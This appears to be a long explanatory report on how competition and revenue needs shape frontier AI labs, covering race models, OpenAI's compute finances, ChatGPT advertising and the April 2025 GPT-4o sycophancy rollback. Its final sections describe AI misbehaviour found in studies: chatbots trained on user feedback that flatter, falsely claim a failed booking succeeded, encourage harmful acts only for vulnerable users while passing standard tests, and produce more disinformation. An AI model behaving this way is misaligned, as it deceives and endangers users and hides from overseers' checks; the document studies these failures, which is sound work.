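In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI labs. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, and labs that finish earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize.

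| What sets the pace | Share of compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is the one that would maximise the labs' joint payoff. That payoff doesn't include the effects on customers or anyone else, so the rule isn't necessarily the best one for society.

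Gan explains the difference in speed through what he calls a hurdle, which is how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. He measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. For N labs, with a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's final value, and a number κ for how strongly an early finish improves the odds of winning it, the hurdle is:

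hurdle = r + (N − 1) × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.25% + 0.50% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month

Under a common rule, a month's delay needs to bring only a 0.25% reduction in danger, to make up for a payoff that is worth slightly less when it arrives a month later. A lab deciding for itself requires another 0.50%. Its delay makes all three labs safer, but it counts only its own third of the benefit, so it requires three times the reduction, or 0.75%. Competition adds the last 7.5%, because a lab that waits a month loses ground to two rivals. With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. In total, a racing lab requires an 8.25% reduction in danger from a month's delay, 33 times as much as under a common rule.

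The 18 months is an input to Gan's model. He took it, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability, and chose the κ that makes them do so. Impatience and the shared hazard could justify only 0.75% of the 8.3%, so the contest had to account for the rest. Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario and that the calibration largely determines the contest's share of the hurdle. The model's outputs are the 69 months and the 6%, which depend on further assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results.

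The result also depends on the chance of catastrophe Gan assumes. In the main scenario, where that chance is 75%, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the shared-hazard problem closes 39%, for an average of 65%. If the assumed chance is 25%, the average falls to 44%. Below about 12%, no strength of contest makes labs choose the assumed racing speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10%, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which he thinks should raise the risk.

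Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. He concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speed as before. It could still make the race less dangerous. If audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further, but labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. Under a common rule, devoting the same share of compute to safety would reduce the risk to 4%.

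The result on speed follows almost directly from how Gan built the model. Labs in the model control their pace only through their research share, which the Accord doesn't limit. An auditor who delayed a training run because of doubts would slow a lab down, but the model doesn't include such an auditor, and Gan says the model doesn't measure how well oversight works.

His treatment of voluntary restraint has a similar limit, because labs in his model fix their pace at the outset and can't punish or reward each other later. If one lab alone adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the safety benefit it would get if all three slowed down. A pledge by all three wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react to each other, and they stop together once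 the danger is high enough. Much of the disagreement about whether voluntary pacing can work is over whether labs could detect a broken promise and respond before it was too late.

Gan finds one other arrangement that would slow labs to the same pace as the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added. In practice, labs would delay publication or keep some of their work private, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

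### How people behave in a race

None of these models establishes that real people trade safety for speed. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 338 people recruited online. They played in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player one step forward and unsafe development one and a half. The points for each round were:

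| Player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A player's risk of a setback rose in proportion to how often they had made unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player who won or tied and then suffered the setback lost everything earned in the task.

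The maximum risk greatly changed how many points players could expect. Over nine rounds, a player who always chose unsafe against a rival who always chose safe could expect about 109 points if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 49 if it was 60% and 12 if it was 90%. Two players who both stayed safe could expect 59 each. Yet people often chose unsafe development even in the 90% group, and Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers had preregistered predictions of both effects.

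The rival's last move did predict unsafe play. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their main predictions had failed, so it needs a new test, but it has strong statistical support.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe next, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate is that those further ahead were more likely to choose unsafe next.

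The experiment also can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group that developed the technology alone. And the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in the models a catastrophe destroys everyone's stake.

Better evidence on competition comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The archive scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so its quality can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion of the paper.

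Hill and Stein used what researchers knew before starting each project to predict how many citations each protein would attract. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams than projects at the 10th. Scientists also finished them more than two months faster, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein checked whether work on promising proteins was worse because those proteins are harder to work out. They looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures and who publish only about a fifth of them in journals. If difficulty were the cause, the quality of these groups' work on promising proteins should have fallen as much as it did for other scientists, but it fell less. In a separate survey, they randomly varied how much competition scientists were told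 to expect. Those told to expect more said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

This is the strongest evidence here that racing itself makes people careless, and the pattern of skipped checks is close to what critics fear from AI labs. But these scientists were competing for credit, so it isn't evidence about profit. Later teams were also able to redo many of the poor structures and recover most of the lost quality, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. AI developers can also withdraw a bad chatbot, but the race models concern disasters that can't be undone.

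### The choice the models leave out

All the AI race models above reduce a lab's decision to a single scale from speed to safety. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, teams choose a level of precaution; in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms choose when to stop; and in Gan's, labs choose how much compute to put into research. None of these models includes a choice between a chatbot tuned for daily visits and one tuned for correct answers. The economic models of innovation cover choices between projects but leave out catastrophe.

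In the race models, labs slow down only to protect themselves, and they accept a high risk of catastrophe even though it would ruin them. A product that harms some of its users doesn't ruin the lab and may keep earning money, so the lab has less reason to hold back than the models assume. But the reward for being first with such a product is probably smaller too, which weakens the pressure to rush.

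In one remark, Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research toward approaches where cutting corners gains a team little, and favouring some technological paths over others. By their formula, with two teams and e = 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 makes skill count for twice as much compared with risk-taking, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero. Each team's expected payoff doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, so both would prefer to compete on the path where μ is 2. But the model sets μ in advance, so it can't show whether two rivals would choose that path on their own.

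## How the need for revenue reaches research decisions

Real labs mostly have different people signing contracts for chips, setting sales targets and choosing experiments, whereas the race models treat a lab as a single decision-maker that weighs profit against danger. A researcher may never hear a commercial argument against her project but still be unable to get enough chips to run it. Outsiders know a good deal about the contracts and targets, but much less about how they affect individual projects.

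### The bill for computing power

OpenAI's largest expense is compute, the computing power it uses to train models and run them for customers. In February 2026, an unnamed source told Reuters that the company aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030 (Business Standard, *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier spoken of $1.4 trillion. A July report gave a projection of $750 billion (Hess, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, 2026), while a company presentation from the same month gave $856 billion (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

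The Financial Times saw a copy of the presentation, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* summarises the forecasts in it:

| OpenAI's forecast, 2026 to 2030 | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | 840 |
| Spending on compute | 856 |
| Other spending | 262 |
| Shortfall | 278 |

Compute alone would cost more than all the revenue OpenAI expects, even though it expects revenue to grow about 77% a year, from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If total revenue were 10% below the forecast and spending stayed the same, the shortfall would grow to $362 billion.

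Investors have to cover the shortfall. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, but by its own projections that money could run out in 2028. It will have to raise more before then, and investors will look closely at growth. A product that brings in customers this year therefore helps the company pay its bills and raise its next round, while research that might prevent harm in five years does neither.

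The pressure this creates depends on how much of the spending OpenAI could still cancel. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimates that the contracts OpenAI has disclosed would cost $614 billion through 2030 if they all went ahead on schedule (reported by 杨, 2026, in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). That is about 70% of the July figure, though the two may not cover exactly the same things. OpenAI pays as data centres come into service, so delays and cancellations would reduce the bill.

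A company that expects more customers also has good reason to order more chips, so a large compute budget doesn't prove that costs are driving the search for revenue. But once the company has signed the contracts, it needs revenue from those customers to pay for the chips.

Those customers also compete with researchers for chips. The Information reported that the cost of running OpenAI's models for users rose fourfold in 2025, according to Business Standard. Research that makes a product cheaper to run frees up chips for other work. A study of whether long conversations harm lonely users uses chips and may lead to a recommendation to shorten those conversations.

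### What investors can demand

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, to raise money for compute. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the first round. The cap would have mattered if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, but it did little to reduce ordinary commercial pressure, because a first-round investor who put in $10 million still gained from growth until the stake had paid out $1 billion.

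In 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic already had. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The stake makes the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world, but it also gives the body meant to restrain the company a large financial interest in the company's success.

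Anthropic gives a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they have less reason than the OpenAI Foundation to want a high share price. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The company also has to pay for chips no matter who appoints its directors.

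The duty to balance profit against a public purpose is hard for outsiders to enforce. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for neglecting this duty. A user harmed by a chatbot can't sue on that basis, though they may have other legal claims.

A stock-market listing would subject either lab to quarterly results and a daily share price, both of which reward growth that investors can see soon. A listing also requires disclosure, which makes bad decisions harder to hide. OpenAI cited public concern about the risks of AI when it postponed its listing, but Tom's Hardware reports that some experts suspected it was also worried about how the market would value a company with such large losses.

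### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder and major early funder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had betrayed its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. OpenAI answered that Musk, who by then owned the rival lab xAI, was trying to sabotage a competitor.

In May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (The Free Press Journal, *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop after the timing question if they found the claims late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese. So they never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

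Musk said he would appeal, but he had not yet filed a notice when Mondaq reported on the case. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still before the court, and the judge had appointed a mediator.

The evidence on motive is mixed. OpenAI's lawyers showed that in 2018 Musk himself agreed that the organisation probably needed a for-profit arm because it could not otherwise afford to build and run large models. This supports the view that the cost of compute pushed OpenAI toward investors. But the case also made public Brockman's private journals, including a 2017 entry in which he asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. OpenAI said that Musk's side had quoted the journals selectively.

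Brockman could have wanted both the chips and the money, so the two pieces of evidence don't conflict. Both are years older than ChatGPT and concern how OpenAI would raise money, so they are weak evidence about why the company later chose one product or training method over another. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes testimony about Altman's honesty, which is also weak evidence on that question.

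### How advertising came to ChatGPT

Altman called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, according to Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. By late 2025 OpenAI was working on it, but on 2 December Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. According to PPC Land, he postponed advertising along with several new products, including AI agents for health and shopping. In this case, OpenAI delayed a quicker source of income to protect the product on which its future revenue depends.

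The delay was short. According to Storyboard18, Altman confirmed in January 2026 that ads were coming and cited the cost of infrastructure and the wish to serve people who would rather not pay. His explanation explicitly links this product decision to the cost of compute.

Before testing ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI published its limits on them in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Ads would be clearly labelled and would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and advertisers would not see conversations. During the test, OpenAI would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or next to sensitive subjects such as health and politics. The company also said it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

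OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February with adults in the United States who used the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. Users can turn off this personalisation, and those on the free version can refuse ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

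Zoë Hitzig, who had worked for two years on how OpenAI builds and prices its models, resigned the same day. She objected that OpenAI was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), though she did not oppose advertising itself and expected the first ads to follow the rules. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts because they think it has no ulterior purpose, and she feared that advertising would lead to those disclosures being used to manipulate them.

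In the essay, which DT Next reprinted, she cited Facebook as a precedent. She argued that it had promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then gave up both under pressure from an advertising business that rewarded engagement. She proposed using profits from some customers to pay for free access for others or, failing that, subjecting the company's use of personal data to binding independent oversight. She also suggested putting the data under a trust with a legal duty to users.

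In SiliconANGLE's account, Altman was responding to Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, which mocked chatbot advertising, and not directly to Hitzig. He said OpenAI would never run ads as intrusive as the ones Anthropic depicted, and that advertising gives people who can't afford a subscription access to better AI. Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, can refuse advertising more easily.

By 21 October 2026, ChatGPT showed ads in 89 countries, still only on the free and Go plans, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used its ads, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* gives an outside estimate that about 60,000 were active early that month. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a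 year. The company had first predicted $2.4 billion for 2026.

A billion dollars in advertising revenue is about 2.5% of what OpenAI earns at its third-quarter rate, and would pay for roughly two days of compute in an average year of the July plan. Advertising is still too small to influence research much. It would have to grow many times over to cover a meaningful share of the compute bill, and Hitzig warned about what the company might do to achieve that growth.

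So far there is no evidence that ads have changed ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, though it hasn't published the data. The ad labels have become less conspicuous. AdExchanger describes a change from a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top to an ad with no box and a label off to the side. OpenAI maintains that its ads remain distinct from answers. The redesign is the kind of gradual change that Hitzig predicted, and it required no change to the written rules, though one redesign doesn't establish a pattern.

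The promise about time spent also doesn't cover how often people come back, and OpenAI examined usage patterns, among other things, before it released the flattering GPT-4o update. Advertising could affect answers even if nobody intended it to. If an A/B test counted higher advertising income as success, the company might choose a chattier version of the model because its users saw more ads. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI runs its tests this way.

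### Chips and time for safety work

OpenAI has made one public promise about the share of compute that safety research would get. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date to this work over four years. The promise didn't cover compute secured later, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of it. OpenAI also didn't make clear whether the team would get the full 20% every year or only 5%.

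The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The journalist Jeremy Kahn then cited about half a dozen unnamed people who said that the team never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. The company said it would spread the team's work across its other research teams.

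Leike's account is good evidence of a shortage, since he led the team and complained under his own name. The claim about the 20% rests on anonymous sources, and there are no public figures to check it against. It is also unclear where the chips went. Some may have gone to serving ChatGPT's customers and some to training the next model, which is also research but has a clear commercial use.

Testing before release has to fit a launch date as well as a budget. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to examine a new model. Testers of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

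Automation lets a lab run far more tests in a week than it could in 2023, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Competition probably explains part of the hurry. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, Altman said he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases (Fortune, 2025).

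The same article covered the departure of Steven Adler, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who called the race to build human-level AI a very risky gamble. Adler objected to competition between labs, Hitzig to a source of income, and Leike to how the company divided its resources. KIVI-TV's *AI safety shake-up* links resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026 to the question of whether commercial pressure now outweighs safety. Counting departures is a poor way to answer that question, because people leave for many reasons and those who are content to stay rarely write publicly about it. A resignation is better evidence when the person describes a specific decision that others can check, as Leike and Hitzig did.

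### What corporate labs publish

Labs don't disclose how they divide their research budgets, but outsiders can count their papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An AI model classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The researchers counted each paper toward an institution only in proportion to its share of the paper's authors, which reduced the totals to 1,527 corporate papers and 3,578 academic ones.

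Strauss and his co-authors then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks of AI products, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "sycophancy". They found 67 corporate papers (4%) and 217 academic papers (6%). They conclude that companies severely neglect the risks that appear once a product is in use, and they blame commercial incentives and an intellectual tradition that puts future catastrophe ahead of present harm.

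The difference between companies and universities is small. If companies had matched the academic rate, they would have published about 26 more papers on these subjects in five years. Universities don't sell chatbots, so profit can't be the main reason that both groups publish so little in these areas. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% compared with 12% for universities.

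The totals hide a more interesting pattern. The counts for individual subjects give these rates:

| Subject | Corporate papers per 1,000 | Academic papers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |

Relative to their output, companies publish twice as much as universities on errors that paying customers complain about, and about a third as much on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This fits the economics of unpriced harm, but the corporate figures are based on 24 papers about such errors and 8 about misinformation, so a few missed papers could change them substantially. Companies and universities publish on persuasion and flattery at nearly the same rate, although the commercial explanation should apply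 most directly there. The sample included no papers from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

Publication counts can also mislead because of what they leave out. The keyword search misses papers that describe flattery in other words. Strauss and his co-authors excluded system cards, the reports labs issue with new models, and these contain much of what companies disclose about testing. A paper by two people counts as much as one that took a large team a year. Most importantly, companies can study their users without publishing anything. A lab that ran hundreds of unpublished A/B tests on how its chatbot changes people's habits would appear in this data to have done no research on the subject.

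## Training chatbots on user approval

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is probably the best-documented case of user approval shaping a commercial chatbot. The company withdrew the update because it made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI published an account of its mistakes, and journalists later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

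### How a rating becomes a habit

ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and sometimes they choose between two replies. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed users such pairs millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on data distilled from their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, or "local user preference optimization".

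Reinforcement learning needs a score for every reply the model writes, including replies that no user has seen. Labs usually get these scores by training a second model on the ratings to predict how people would rate a new reply. The score reflects whether a reply is likely to please people but not why, so a clear explanation and an undeserved compliment can receive the same reward.

Approval is normally one reward among several. A lab can make a chatbot more likely to flatter users by giving approval too much weight, but also by adding new rewards that each look harmless. Suppose a user says she is cutting off her sister for forgetting her birthday. A candid reply suggests phoning the sister first, while an approving reply tells the user she is right. The lab's main reward is for accurate and helpful answers, and it is considering adding two more, each with a weight of 0.2. The first is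 the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, which is 0.55 for the candid reply and 0.90 for the approving one. The second is the predicted chance that the user keeps chatting, which is 0.50 for the candid reply and 0.70 for the approving one. All the numbers are invented.

| Rewards in use | Candid reply | Approving reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Main reward and thumbs-up | 0.91 | 0.88 |
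| Main reward and further chatting | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| All three | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The candid reply still scores higher when either addition is used alone, so a lab that tested them separately would see no problem. When both are used, the approving reply scores higher by 0.01. Training repeats the comparison over a huge number of prompts, so even a preference this small can become a habit if it always favors the same kind of reply.

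User approval can also shape the product after training, through A/B tests. A lab might train five versions without using any ratings, and one might happen to be more flattering than the rest. If the lab releases whichever version brings people back most often, it may well release that one.

Labs have good reasons to want user ratings. Users provide them for free, whereas labs have to pay professional annotators, as *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out. Ratings can also help a lab adapt its chatbot to individual tastes, and satisfied users come back, which helps the lab's business.

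Facebook had tried something similar with its news feed. In January 2018 it announced that it would favour posts likely to make people interact with each other, and Mark Zuckerberg said he expected this to reduce the time people spent on the site. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, the new ranking gave a post one point for a like and thirty for a substantial comment. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent or toxic material were unusually common among the posts people reshared. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had turned to harsher attacks because those spread further. Anger also leads people to interact with posts, so interaction was a less reliable sign that they valued a post than it had seemed.

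### The update of April 2025

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to its longer account, published on 2 May, the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of the changes was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

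OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases. The table above shows the same kind of interaction. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no weights, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

The tests before the launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert staff who tried it by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of the required pre-release tests measured it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

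OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about a day.

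OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to have volunteers try models before launch. It also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with praise that people enjoy at first but soon regret, though a user can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that always takes their side.

### Version HH

Seven months later, the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Some of the employees interviewed spoke with the company's permission and others anonymously. Like OpenAI, the article attributes the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked, but it differs from the company's account on three points.

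OpenAI wrote that users in the A/B test liked the new version, known internally as HH. Four employees told the Times that these users were also more likely to come back to it daily, and that this helped make it the standout among the candidates. OpenAI's account doesn't include the test's findings on usage.

The accounts also describe the warnings differently. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more worried about tone and style. According to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if nobody recorded the complaint in the formal test results. The difference matters because a manager can more easily overrule a vague concern than a specific fault that staff have named.

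The third difference concerns the remedy. OpenAI said the older version it restored was more balanced. The Times identifies that version as GG, an update from late March, and reports that it was sycophantic too. Altman seemed to agree at the time, when he posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people went back to a chatbot that still flattered them, though less noticeably than HH.

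### From rollback to retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. The company planned to shut GPT-4o down, but users protested, and within days Altman restored it for paying customers.

Some people also found GPT-5 cold. In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly".

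In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said 0.1% of users still chose the model every day. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts that at about 100,000 people, using an estimate of 100 million daily users. If the percentage instead refers to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, the number would be about 800,000.

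The remaining GPT-4o users were extremely loyal, and some tried to rebuild the model through the interface OpenAI sells to software developers. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help isolated people practise their social skills, and that some users might grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. Retiring the model disappointed paying customers who badly wanted to keep it, but they were such a small share of users that the decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would accept a large commercial loss for safety.

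### What models learn from simulated users

Five months before HH, Williams and colleagues had shown in simulations that training on user feedback could produce behavior worse than flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the results, then repeated the process.

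Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when simulated users wanted to hear it. In another setting, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of them in the conversation, and gave harmful encouragement only to them while behaving properly with the other 98%. This is a serious problem for any lab that relies on averages, because an A/B test that averages all users' responses would barely register what happened to 2% of them.

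The safeguards tested in the study worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. Another safeguard used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often gave the manipulative models about the same scores as the original model.

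The researchers set up the simulated users to behave this way, and in one of the four settings they assumed that harmful choices turned out well for the user, which they call unrealistic. They saw the same pattern in larger models, but none was close to the frontier, even by 2024 standards. The experiment still shows that a chatbot can learn to target vulnerable people without anyone intending it.

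In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience's approval in simulated markets, elections and social media. They told two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to stay truthful while writing sales pitches, campaign statements or posts about the news. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom compared two messages and chose one.

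El and Zou trained the models that write the messages in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learns to predict the audience's comments on both messages. They then tested each trained model against its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories, and used GPT-4o to check for harmful content.

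Their summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. These numbers need some unpacking. Nobody bought or clicked on anything: "6.3%" means that the audience preferred the trained model's pitches 56.3% of the time, 6.3 points better than an even split. The sales pair also combines results from two training methods, as the fuller results show:

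| Task and model | Training method | Wins against the original model | Harmful messages, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% to 2.41% deceptive |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% deceptive |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% disinformation |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% disinformation |

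The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those checks the trained and original models had identical rates, so this increase could easily be noise. The disinformation result for Qwen is much stronger, because the number of posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 and the three checks closely agreed. But Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9% under the same training, even though its posts also became more popular.

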